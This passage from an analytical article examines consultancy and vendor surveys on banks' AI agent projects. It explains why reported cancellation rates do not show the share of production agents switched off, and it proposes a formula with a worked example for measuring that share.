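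The mix of pilots and production agents matters even more. If all 41 cancelled projects were pilots, the banks would have switched off none of their production agents, but if 20 of the 41 were in production, they would have switched off all of them. A 41% cancellation rate is therefore compatible with banks having switched off anywhere from 0% to 100% of their production agents.

All the figures in the table except MIT's come from companies that sell research or advice. Gartner ends its forecast by directing clients to a report on how to avoid failure with agents. Accenture, McKinsey, KPMG, PwC and Grant Thornton advise companies on AI, and Evident sells research to banks. The claim about Canadian banks also came from a vendor, ServiceNow.

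The most useful finding for a consultancy's business is that most companies struggle with AI while a few succeed by following good practices, which the consultancy can teach. It would have little to sell if AI worked for every company without help, or for none. Accenture's front-runners and McKinsey's high performers both fit the pattern of a successful few. The finding may still be true, since new technology often pays off first for a well-run minority, but the surveys rely heavily on companies' own accounts of their success.

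### Counting agents that banks switch off

None of these publishers measures the share of production agents that banks have switched off, and Evident's other count covers only launches. The closest figure is probably in McKinsey's survey, where about one respondent in ten said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI agents. At financial institutions, 24% of 154 respondents said these costs had constrained their use of AI of any kind. But a bank can constrain an agent without switching it off, for example by capping how often staff use it.

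The missing number would be simple to calculate:

*Share switched off in a year = production agents switched off ÷ production agents at the start of the year*

The numerator must count only agents that were running at the start of the year, and the bank has to record why each one stopped. Suppose a bank starts the year with 40 agents in production and removes 10 by the end. It replaces six with better tools, switches off two after security problems, and switches off two because they showed no measurable result. The bank has removed 25% of its agents and switched off 10%, but it switched off only 5% for lack of measurable results, the reason in The Logic's article.

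KPMG asks banks every quarter whether they are deploying agents. It could also ask how many of the agents they had in production a year earlier are still running, and what happened to the rest.
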